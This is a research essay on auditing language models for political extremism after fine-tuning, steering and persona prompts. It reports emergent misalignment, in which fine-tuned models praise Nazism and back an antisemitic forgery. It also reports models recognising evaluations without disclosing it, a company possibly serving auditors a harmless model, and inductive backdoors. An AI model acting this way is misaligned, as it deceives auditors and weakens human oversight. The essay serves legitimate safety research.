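On a scale where 0.50 is neutral, ThinkTank-Right's average went from 0.58 to 0.51. An auditor would again conclude that the model had become more balanced, although about a quarter of its responses to the extreme-views prompts were now above the threshold. ThinkTank-Left moved further on the left-right scale, but its responses exceeded the threshold about a fifth as often. Ranking the two models by how far they shifted would wrongly rate ThinkTank-Left as the more extreme.

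The shifts were measured on ordinary questions and the tail rates on provocative ones. The datasets also differ in size and subject, and each model comes from a single training run. The figures are therefore poor evidence that right-wing text is more dangerous than left-wing text, but better evidence that a small average shift doesn't rule out a large change in the tail.

An attempt to undo the damage had a similar result. The researchers retrained Econ-Right on its 200 economics answers mixed with 200 generic ones about subjects such as programming. The average left-right shift fell from −0.20 to −0.02, a reduction of about 90%. In the second run, the hard-right extremity score fell from 0.40 to 0.22, compared with 0.14 for the reference model, which removed only about 70% of the increase. A developer who checked only the left-right shift would have thought the problem was solved. However,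 the intervals around the extremity scores are wide enough that the difference may not be real.

Food-Pseudo became extreme on both sides without any political training. It was fine-tuned on 100 deliberately false answers about food safety, such as advice to trust the senses over a thermometer. It scored 0.63 on the hard-right prompts and 0.60 on the hard-left ones, so its average response partly went along with whichever extreme view the prompt suggested. Because the two scores are nearly equal, they would largely cancel out in a left-right average.

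The most likely reason is that Food-Pseudo had learned to accept any claim that challenges mainstream opinion. On 40 prompts in which users described delusions or dangerous plans, it scored 0.10 for pushing back, compared with 0.74 for the reference model. It wrote approvingly about a claim that an antisemitic forgery was genuine, and it played down the number of deaths at Tiananmen Square. Its accuracy on school mathematics also fell from 94.6% to 78.4%, so part of the change may be a general loss of ability. The other GPT-4.1 models tested on mathematics scored within one percentage point of the reference model.

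Graham and colleagues report no OpinionQA or compass score for Food-Pseudo. When they trained Google's Gemma-3 on the same data, the judge's left-right score barely changed (+0.01), but the model picked right-wing options more often in the forced-choice test. A single-axis audit would therefore plausibly have missed Food-Pseudo, but this is unproven.

### Changes that left-right scores did register

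The results for Music-Right are strong evidence in favour of left-right scores. Its compass position moved almost 12 points on the economic axis and more than 14 on the social one, into the right-authoritarian quadrant, and its OpinionQA lean shifted from Democratic to Republican. Its hard-right extremity score of 0.65 was the highest of any model in the study, so an auditor who saw the left-right scores move would have been correct to check for hard-right outputs.

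A German questionnaire gave the same result. The Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice tool from the Federal Agency for Civic Education, asks users about 38 policy proposals and compares their answers with the parties' own. A user gets two points for sharing a party's position, one if either the user or the party is neutral, and none if they disagree. Graham and colleagues used the 2021 edition. These are some of the agreement scores, as a percentage of the maximum of 76 points:

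| Model | Die Linke (left) | Greens | FDP (free-market) | AfD (far right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 82.8 | 86.1 | 48.9 | 24.2 |
| Econ-Right | 65.9 | 74.6 | 63.2 | 33.7 |
| Econ-Right-Assistant | 44.4 | 55.5 | 76.6 | 49.7 |
| Music-Right | 10.0 | 17.8 | 65.2 | 88.8 |

Of the six parties in the comparison, Music-Right agreed most with the AfD, the furthest right. An audit that matched models to parties would have flagged Music-Right but not Econ-Right, which still agreed most with the Greens.

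The left-right scores were also a reasonable guide to hard-right extremity across models. Nine models have both an OpinionQA lean and extremity scores. The correlation between the lean and hard-right extremity, calculated here from the published figures, is −0.84, so models closer to Republicans were usually more extreme on the hard-right prompts. Without Music-Right, the correlation weakens to −0.54. The correlation with hard-left extremity is only 0.20, partly because Econ-Right scored almost as high as the left-wing models. Nine versions of one model are too few for precise estimates, but the left-right scores do carry some information about extremism.

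If an audit measures bias as distance from zero, Music-Right looks about as biased as the reference model, in the opposite direction, because their leans are −0.058 and +0.047. To see the effect of fine-tuning, the auditor would have to notice that the score had moved by 0.105. That shift came mostly from Music-Right moving away from Democrats, and it didn't make the model typical of Republicans. Music-Right's closeness to Republicans, 0.677, was lower than Econ-Right's, and its closeness to the public as a whole, 0.644, was the lowest of the nine.

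A score also cannot show movement past the end of its scale. Econ-Left reached −10.00, the left limit of the compass's economic axis, so any further move to the left on economics would not appear in its score.

### Compass scores after non-political training

A large change in a compass score does not prove that a model has acquired an ideology. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets. Four datasets were political, such as news articles and conversations with voters about politics. The others were film reviews, general chat, solutions to maths problems and summaries of scientific papers. The researchers then compared each fine-tuned model's compass scores with the original's, using ten prompts and several text-generation settings.

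In the paper's summary table, scores changed significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons after training on neutral text and in 24 of 32 after training on political text. The changes were also similar in size. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and task in the detailed results, the economic score moved by 1.26 points after neutral training and 1.24 after political training, while the social score moved by 0.83 and 1.01 points respectively. Mistral 7B's economic score moved by 4.28 points after training on summaries of scientific papers, but by only 2.36 after training on summaries of political news.

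Few people would expect someone's views on taxation to change after reading scientific abstracts. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the results cast doubt on the compass as a measure of models' politics. The training may instead have changed the models' political answers in some way that nobody has identified. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show that the content of the data never matters, because versions of a model trained on political and neutral data often ended up at different points on the compass.

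The economics models show the same problem. Econ-Right moved 4.38 points to the right on the economic axis, but Econ-Balanced moved even further, by 4.88 points. Without the balanced model for comparison, an auditor would have attributed Econ-Right's whole movement to the ideology of its right-wing training data. OpinionQA did better, since it placed Econ-Right closer to Republicans than Econ-Balanced was.

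Music-Right's result is harder to explain this way. Its shifts of 12 and 14 points are far larger than the average changes after neutral training, although the comparison is between different models. Music-Right also moved in the same direction on OpinionQA, the Wahl-O-Mat and the judge's left-right scale. An auditor can have more confidence in a shift when several independent tests agree.

### Weaker results on Gemma-3

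Graham and colleagues repeated the left-right part of their study on Gemma-3 12B, a small open model. The effects were weaker, with average shifts of −0.04 for Econ-Right and +0.09 for Econ-Left, compared with −0.20 and +0.20 on GPT-4.1. Econ-Balanced shifted by −0.06, so the balanced data moved Gemma further right than the right-wing data did. In the forced-choice test, the three models still came out in the expected order. The researchers don't report extremity scores for Gemma, so it is unknown whether its answers became more extreme.

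They also chose the test categories themselves and acknowledge that their method can't detect shifts on dimensions they didn't anticipate. The extremity prompts have the same limitation, because a model that had come to favour theocracy or military rule might score low on both the hard-right and hard-left prompts.

### An inferred persona

Fine-tuning a model on answers about economics can change what it writes about race. Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would give the training answers, and then answers other questions as that person would. Views on different subjects tend to go together in the text that models learn from, so a model could infer a whole outlook from a few views.

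The idea comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer contained a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. Afterwards the model gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original gave none. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers praised Nazi ideology. The rate of harmful or malicious answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models, which may be relevant to the small effects on Gemma-3.

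The best evidence that the model infers something about character is a control experiment. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same flawed code, but in this version the user asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. This model did not become broadly misaligned. Since the code was identical, the difference must come from what the request implied about the assistant's intentions.

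Other researchers have found that an internal feature of such models, which they call a "toxic persona", becomes stronger after training on insecure code. Strengthening this feature makes a model misbehave and weakening it suppresses the misbehaviour, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Betley and colleagues nevertheless describe the cause of emergent misalignment as an open question.

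Unlike insecure code and false advice, a defensible answer about taxation is not bad behaviour. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a 2025 study by Jan Betley and others, may be a closer precedent. Graham and colleagues cite it as showing that even harmless training data, such as outdated names for birds, can cause unexpected changes in a model's apparent identity.

Several results are consistent with the idea that fine-tuning gave the models personas. Econ-Right accepted race science when the prompt presented it academically but resisted conspiracy theories, and it pushed back against users' delusions slightly more than the reference model did (0.82 against 0.74). This pattern fits a contrarian economist persona better than a loss of safety training. Music-Classical wrote like a conservative professor about transgender people but moved to the left on the environment.

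Both the tone and the content of the training data affected the scores. Rewriting the right-leaning economics answers in a friendly assistant style, while keeping the same arguments, reduced the average shift from −0.20 to −0.13. After training on food-safety advice that was accurate but written in the voice of a wellness magazine, a model called Food-Scientish moved almost halfway along a scale from scientific to credulous on other health questions.

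But these are interpretations of outputs, and the researchers didn't look for a persona inside the models. One of their results suggests a simpler process. When asked about directions, models trained on right-leaning economics chose the physical right, or starboard, 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the reference model and 42% for Econ-Left. An economist's personality wouldn't explain this preference. Graham and colleagues think it may come from a shallow association between words, and similar associations could account for part of the political shift too.

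In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against the persona explanation. They fine-tuned models on harmful data, such as insecure code and bad medical advice, then asked them hundreds of unrelated questions. Questions closer to the training data in the original model's activations got more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. When the researchers instead told models without this fine-tuning to act evil, they found no consistent relationship between distance and harm (−0.08 on average). If fine-tuning had simply switched on an evil persona, one might expect the fine-tuned models to behave like the prompted ones. Changing the format of the training data, for instance from advice to code, while keeping the content the same also cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

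The correlation overstates how predictable individual answers are, because Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the model layer that gave the best result. They also didn't test political data. A persona could also appear more strongly in situations that resemble the training, which would fit both sets of findings. Econ-Right moved slightly further on criminal justice than on economics, so closeness of subject can't fully explain its shift, though the reference model also started further left on criminal justice and had more room to move.

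Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested whether a model would infer a political identity from the sports teams it was trained to prefer. Terry trained one version to prefer teams from the US coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions moved well away from the original model's political beliefs, but they usually gave similar answers to each other, with no clear lean either way. This is evidence against a simple regional persona, and another case in which a left-right score would miss much of the change.

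Part of the explanation may be that models use some of the same components for political topics in general. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained four small models on openly left-wing or right-wing answers about one topic at a time, such as immigration or crime. They looked for neurons, the individual units of the network, whose activity differed between the left-wing and right-wing versions. About 4% of neurons differed whatever the topic. When they copied the activity of these neurons from a right-wing version into the original model, its answers moved to the right across topics.

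Freezing these neurons during training reduced the spillover to other topics by only 20% on average, so most of it must come from something else. A general left-right switch would also fit Music-Right better than Econ-Right, because Econ-Right's extremity scores rose on both sides. Zhang and colleagues had a judge label every response as left or right, so their results can't show whether the same neurons make answers more extreme.

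## What steering and prompting move besides the left-right position

An operator can also change a model's politics without training it, by steering its activations or describing a role in the system prompt. The aim is usually narrow, such as making the model more conservative. But both methods can change other things too, and a left-right score may show only the intended change.

### How steering works

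To steer a model, a researcher first needs a direction in its activations $h$. The researcher records $h$ for a set of left-wing texts and a set of right-wing texts, averages each set and subtracts the left-wing average from the right-wing one. Scaling the result to length 1 gives the direction $v$. While the model writes, the researcher replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ should make the text more right-wing and a negative one more left-wing. The researcher then scores the text as in any other audit.

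Subtracting the average activation for left-wing texts from the average for right-wing texts captures every average difference between the two sets, not just the intended one. Suppose the right-wing texts are 2 units higher along an economic direction and 1 unit higher along a perpendicular direction for authority. The difference has length $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.24$, so scaling it to length 1 gives the steering vector $v = (0.89, 0.45)$. Each unit of steering then adds 0.45 units of authority, even if the researcher only wants to change the economic position. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that single-axis concepts can confuse different things in this way, and they learn separate directions for several political dimensions.

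The same geometry limits what an audit can detect. Let $u$ be the direction, also of length 1, along which the audit's score changes. If the cosine between $v$ and $u$ is 0.6, then

$$v = 0.6u + 0.8w$$

where $w$ is perpendicular to $u$, because $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$. With $\alpha = 10$, the activations move 6 units along $u$ and 8 units along $w$. The score registers the 6 units and misses the 8. Steering harder doesn't help, since both parts grow together.

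The calculation doesn't show whether those 8 units affect the model's output. Most perpendicular directions may have no effect on what it writes, and its later layers transform the activations in ways that are only approximately linear.

### Steering along the congressional scale

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction in models' activations that matches NOMINATE, the scale political scientists derive from votes in Congress. They asked three small open models to write a statement as each of 552 US politicians from the 2019–2021 Congress, and recorded the activations of the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text. For each head they fitted a *probe*, a linear formula that predicts a politician's NOMINATE score from the activations.

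The best probe in each model predicted scores that correlated at about 0.85 with the real scores of politicians left out of the fitting. More flexible formulas did hardly any better, so a straight line seems to describe well how these models represent the left-right scale. When the models wrote in the name of 400 news outlets, the probes' predictions also correlated with human ratings of the outlets' slant, at 0.72 to 0.80.

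Kim and colleagues then used the probes' coefficients as steering directions and generated 1,134 short essays on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o, whose ratings had closely matched those of ten human annotators on a sample, rated each essay's slant on a seven-point scale. With at least 64 heads steered, the correlation between steering strength $\alpha$ and slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for Mistral and Vicuna. Steering clearly shifted the slant, but much of the variation had other causes. Above a strength of 30 in either direction, the text became incoherent or incomplete.

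Steering also changed the length of the essays. On gun control and climate change, the models wrote much more when steered to the left than to the right. This difference in length could distort an extremity score like the one Graham and colleagues used, which rates brief rejections as more extreme than detailed ones.

Kim and colleagues trained their probes on only the first NOMINATE dimension, using scores from a Congress in which NOMINATE placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the rest of the Squad among the moderate Democrats. Those four scores were probably wrong. Four politicians out of 552 can't have shifted the direction the probes learned by much, but a direction fitted to a left-right score inherits the score's mistakes.

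### The same direction in five languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect with the Political Compass test. They computed a steering direction from the difference between the model's activations on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts, then added it at 256 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. In English, the model's position moved toward the intended side under all 11 prompt wordings. The same direction also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that it captures more than English vocabulary.

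In some languages, though, the model stopped giving usable answers. These are the average numbers of refusals and irrelevant answers at a strength of 25:

| Language | No steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

The paper labels these figures as counts, but its text treats similar figures as percentages. The liberal-steered model failed on about half of the 62 propositions in Turkish if they are counts, or a third if they are percentages. A compass position alone would not show these failures. If missing answers are scored as zero, they also pull the position toward the centre and make the steering look milder than it was.

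### Side effects on other behaviours

The most systematic evidence on side effects comes from outside politics. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) defined 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and strictness in refusing requests. They built a steering direction for each and tested them on three small open models. A judge model scored the responses on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a 1-to-4 scale.

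Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, depending on the model. The typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and a few exceeded a full point. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model doesn't alone explain the side effects. Much of the pattern was a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, which makes the change in essay length under political steering less surprising.

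Cosines between steering directions, and similar measures, explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that the cosine between two directions is the same whichever one is used for steering, while the side effects often differ. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. The split into 0.6 and 0.8 therefore shows that something else may change, but it doesn't reliably predict what.

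Ong and colleagues predicted side effects more accurately by estimating how the added direction changes as it passes through later layers, then comparing the result with a probe for the other behaviour. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, this method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome.

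None of the 67 behaviours is political. The closest to politics are refusing borderline requests, detecting harmful intent and pushing back against a false premise in a question. These matter for extremism because a model needs all three to resist a leading question about race science. Ong and colleagues also cite studies in which steering toward harmless goals, such as an output style, weakened a model's refusals. Steering a model to the left or right would plausibly do the same, but the evidence is indirect.

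### Personas and ideological labels

Most operators will use prompts instead, because steering requires access to a model's internals. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* gave seven open models 200,000 short descriptions of invented people and had the models answer the Political Compass test as each person would. It then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description. The table shows the average change in compass points. Positive numbers mean further right or more authoritarian.

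| Model | Left-libertarian: economic | Left-libertarian: social | Right-authoritarian: economic | Right-authoritarian: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.68 | −1.25 | +1.42 | +2.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74 | −0.95 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.83 | −0.40 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.12 | −1.09 | +1.82 | +1.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.02 | −1.90 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.90 | −1.89 | +5.20 | +6.87 |
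| Qwen 2.5 72B | −1.77 | −2.35 | +5.55 | +6.88 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model as intended, but the left-libertarian label moved three of the four small models to the right on economics. Qwen 2.5 7B moved further right under this label than under the right-authoritarian one. Perhaps the small models reacted to the word "libertarian", which in American usage mostly refers to people who favour free markets, but the study doesn't test this. An auditor who looked only at Qwen's economic score would guess that the operator had asked for right-wing views.

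Even without an added label, descriptions of people in business moved the models to the right, and descriptions of historians moved them to the left. Descriptions of people involved in politics produced unusually many answers in both the authoritarian-right and libertarian-left corners, which would partly cancel out in an average.

Telling a model to be a centrist may barely change its answers. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, models given a centrist role answered much as they did with no role.

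### Movement across axes

Because each label names a position on both axes, these results can't show whether asking for one kind of change also brings another. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) used 12 personas that each targeted one axis. The personas were economically left, economically right, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, with three strengths of each. Seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, received the personas as system prompts and answered 70 questions scored on four axes, for economy, diplomacy, government (liberty to authority) and society (progress to tradition).

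The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in society scores, while the model accounted for less than 3% of either. The first two figures are high partly because the researchers chose personas to be far apart. The small difference between models is more informative, because a model whose scores changed little with the persona would have stood out.

The models tended to combine left-wing economics with progressive values and right-wing economics with traditional ones. They rarely produced the other two combinations, even when the researchers explicitly prompted for them. An operator who wants a free-market assistant could therefore get traditional views on family and religion as well. This tendency also makes it harder to produce an unusual mix of views on purpose, because the models revert to a common one.

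At the highest strength, the economic-left persona treats all wealth as theft. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers with this persona than with the next milder one. For two of those five, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.6, the society score kept moving, so their overall distance from their normal position still grew. The economic score alone would make these two models seem more moderate with the radical persona than with the milder one.

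The models chose the neutral option 1.9% of the time with this persona and 37.9% of the time with none, so they weren't defaulting to neutral answers. Bućan and colleagues consider two possible explanations: training limits extreme answers, or the questionnaire itself imposes a limit. Folded items could cause the questionnaire's limit. For example, a revolutionary might reject a proposal to regulate large companies because it leaves them in private hands, and the scoring key would count that answer as right-wing.

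The study also only partly supports the common claim that models are easier to push to the right. The strongest economic-right persona moved the models 52 points on average, and the strongest economic-left persona moved them 38. But the models started on the left, and the left persona brought them closer to the left extreme (7.9 points away) than the right persona brought them to the right extreme (11.5 points away).

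### The range of positions a model will express

A single point can't describe a model that moves this much. *POW* (Political Overton Windows) proposes measuring a range instead. The Overton window is the range of ideas that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. For a language model, it means the positions the model will express, not those it stays neutral on or refuses to endorse.

Suppose two models both score −2 on a scale from −10 to +10. One will argue only for positions between −4 and 0, whatever the prompt, and the other will argue for anything from −10 to +10. Their normal answers may be equally moderate, but only the second would write propaganda for either extreme. A change to a model could also widen the range of positions it will argue for while its usual position stayed at −2, and a single-axis score would not show this.

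The persona experiment roughly shows how much such ranges vary. Across all 200,000 descriptions, without the added labels, Qwen 2.5 7B covered 14% of the compass's area and Llama 3.1 70B covered 49%. Five of the seven models covered the authoritarian-left quarter least. This is consistent with other models' difficulty playing an authoritarian left-winger, but it may also be because few of the invented people held such views.

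A window's edges depend on how hard the auditor pushes, and agreeing to write a speech for a position is weaker evidence than volunteering the position. For example, when Einwiller and colleagues told models to promote authoritarian views, most did, although the models rarely expressed such views in response to ordinary requests. A window mapped only on the compass's two axes also doesn't cover violence or the rejection of elections.

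### Extremist text after left-right steering

None of these steering studies measured whether moving a model to the left or right also makes it more extreme. Kim and colleagues measured slant and length, and they asked for statements on subjects such as free speech, which were unlikely to draw out extremism. Gurgurov and colleagues used a test with a social axis, but that axis mixes coercion with traditional morality. Bućan and colleagues measured authority separately. Their hardline authoritarian persona moved the average government score from about 56 to 6, where 0 is the authoritarian end, but that persona was written to favor authority. The effect of the purely economic personas on the same score would be more revealing. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, calls for more research on how social dimensions interact inside models.

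Steering could plausibly have extremist side effects, since it often changes behaviours it wasn't aimed at and models bundle political views together. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on free-market economics also made it less resistant to both hard-right and hard-left prompts. But a direction learned from members of Congress mostly reflects differences within mainstream politics. Pushing further along it may produce nonsense before extremism, as it did in the essays at strengths above 30.

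An experiment with existing materials could settle much of this. Researchers could steer a model to the left and right, ask it the leading questions that Graham and colleagues wrote, and compare its answers with those it gives when steered in a random direction.

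## An audit that registers movement toward the fringe

OpenAI's main test for political bias grades how objective its models' responses are, and Anthropic's checks whether its models help both sides equally well. Neither test places a model on a left-right line, so a left-wing answer can't cancel out a right-wing one, as it can when positions are averaged. But a model could do well on both tests and still write propaganda for either extreme.

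### What developers test now

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The topics come from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. The five prompts range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A judge model, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults in each response:

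- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the political stance in the user's message
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

The judge then gives one overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The highest scores among older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

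The rule against amplification would catch a model that answers an angry message with something angrier, as Grok did in July 2025. But none of the five faults depends on how extreme an opinion is. A model that favours a higher minimum wage and one that favours a coup have both presented an opinion as their own, though a judge might well mark the second more harshly. The rule on coverage also doesn't apply when the user asks for only one side, so a requested essay in favour of military rule could pass. And because the reported score is an average, a few very bad responses would barely change it.

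OpenAI also ran its judge on real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. On Claude.ai, about 5.75% of US conversations touch on politics or social issues, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). If the share is similar for ChatGPT, 0.01% of all responses could be as much as 0.17% of the political ones.

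Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether both responses are helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. The even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that pass. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

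Grok 4 therefore did very well, although about two-thirds of its answers in Promptfoo's test were near one end or the other of the left-right scale. The two results are compatible because a model can argue emphatically for both sides.

Adding extremist topics to the pairs would make matters worse. Suppose one prompt requests a defence of a coup against a left-wing government, and the other a defence of a coup against a right-wing one. A model that writes both equally well counts as even-handed, while a model that declines both receives two refusals and probably a lower even-handedness score, since the judge favours helpful responses.

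Anthropic separately measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views, a rate that would fall if the model dropped its caveats. But this is a secondary measure, and it is low even for models that behave normally (46% for Opus 4.1 and 35% for Sonnet 4.5). The judge gives each pair a probability of being even-handed, but Anthropic's published code, *political-neutrality-eval*, converts it to a pass or fail at 0.5, so a pair at 0.55 counts the same as one at 0.99.

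| Behaviour | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Writes better arguments for one side | Registers it, unless the user asked for one side | Registers it |
| Volunteers a fringe opinion | Registers an opinion, not necessarily a fringe one | Only if the two sides get different treatment |
| Amplifies angry messages from both sides | Registers it | Mostly misses it |
| Argues for both extremes on request | Mostly misses it | Misses it, or rewards it |
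| Endorses violence once in 1,000 responses | Barely changes the average | Barely changes the percentage |

Anthropic still uses even-handedness as its standard. Its Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 models scored 99% in October 2026, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, did not find the number of pairs, the judge or the margin of error behind that score in the pages it fetched. It then ran 36 mirror-prompt pairs, and a judge from another company passed two of the Claude models on 34 to 36 of them.

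A model can become more even-handed while getting worse in a more dangerous area. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5 on political prompts but did worse in longer conversations about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion.

### An audit in eight steps

An audit for extremism could keep the developers' tests and add a comparison with an earlier version of the model. Researchers have tried parts of this approach on political output. The other parts are proposals that apply standard statistical methods.

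| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix a reference model | Graham and colleagues did this |
| 2. Run the same open and closed prompts on both versions | Tried by several teams |
| 3. Report the change on each dimension, and the spread | Tried in part |
| 4. Report tail rates for left, right, violence and anti-pluralism | Graham and colleagues reported one combined rate for two models; the division is a proposal |
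| 5. Correct for the judge model's errors | Einwiller and colleagues did this |
| 6. Measure the distance from the reference in any direction | Proposal |
| 7. Train a classifier to tell the versions apart | Proposal |
| 8. Correct for the number of tests, but let one severe result raise an alarm | Proposal |

The reference should stay the same through a series of updates. If each of ten updates raises the tail rate by 0.1 percentage points, no single comparison will look alarming, but the last version will be one point worse than the first. With a commercial model, the auditor should record the exact version and run both versions in the same week, because companies can replace a model without notice. Fine-tuning a third version on neutral text also helps, since compass scores can move far even after training on film reviews.

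The prompts should include survey questions, ordinary requests, and leading questions from both the left and the right. Some should cover themes that fit neither side, such as theocracy or military rule. Some should also run over several turns, because Anthropic's political test stops after one response.

Closed and open prompts can give opposite results. Einwiller and colleagues compared several training stages of Olmo 3, whose developers publish intermediate versions. After instruction tuning, the model gave authoritarian answers more often on closed questionnaires but less often in response to realistic requests. An auditor using only the questionnaires would have reported movement in the wrong direction.

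### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave better when it detects that someone is testing it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model to say when it has noticed a test.

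The problem seems to be growing. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. It mainly covers models that carry out long tasks on their own, but an auditor who judges a chatbot by its visible text depends on some of the same properties.

Anthropic has looked for test awareness in models' internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators linked signs of this awareness to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

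Comparing two versions removes this effect only if both detect the test equally often and change their responses in the same way. Fine-tuning could alter either. An auditor can estimate the effect by writing half the prompts like exam questions and half like real users' messages. If extreme responses are much rarer on the exam-like half, the test probably understates the risk, though the wording itself could explain some of the difference. A developer can also run the same judge on real conversations, as OpenAI did. An outside auditor usually can't. Einwiller and colleagues also point out that a company could in principle serve a harmless model to anyone who looks like an auditor.

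### Who decides what is fringe

A tail rate depends on which responses someone decides are extreme, and governments take an interest in such decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was promoting its neutrality while the Trump administration campaigned against "woke AI". *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that an executive order signed by Donald Trump required AI models to be neutral and nonpartisan, and that Democrats feared it would tilt them to the right. Developers who want government contracts have a reason to adopt whatever definition of "extreme" the current government prefers.

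Even without such pressure, the result depends on how political bias is defined, and Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition. Schaul tested chatbots for *The Washington Post* with questions based on academic research. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. OpenAI had described its own models as close to objective on ordinary prompts. The two tests used different questions and possibly different models, so neither finding refutes the other. OpenAI presents its paper as being about objectivity, but Edwards (2025) argues in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* that it is about something else.

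An auditor could define fringe views by how few people hold them. Surveys can easily measure this, but an audit using that definition would have flagged abolitionist views in 1831. Defining fringe views as those the law prohibits is no better, because an audit in Thailand would then flag criticism of the king.

Violence and anti-pluralism are more defensible grounds for an alarm because they concern how people pursue their aims, not what those aims are. A conservative and a socialist can agree that a model shouldn't recommend murdering legislators or cancelling an election. They might still disagree about some cases, such as whether support for armed resistance to a dictatorship should raise an alarm. When a model moves toward views that are merely unusual, the audit can report the movement without treating it as a fault.

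The choice of raters also matters. Einwiller and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators share a cultural background and that others might have reached different conclusions. To address this, an auditor can have left-wing and right-wing raters label the same responses separately. If the left-wing raters mark 40 responses as extreme, the right-wing raters mark 60 and the two groups agree on 30, the auditor should publish all three numbers and some examples.

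Measuring distance from the reference, or training a classifier, requires no definition of fringe, because both methods detect any change. They could still cause political harm, because a government could use them to check that a new model hadn't become more critical of its leaders.

### Arguments on request, quotations and role-play

Graham and colleagues cite a response by Econ-Left, their model with left-leaning economics training, as a sign of openness to political violence. The response included the claim that a real redistribution of power usually requires violence or a credible threat of it. But the model had been prompted to make the strongest case for violent revolution, so a model with no such openness could have produced much the same response.

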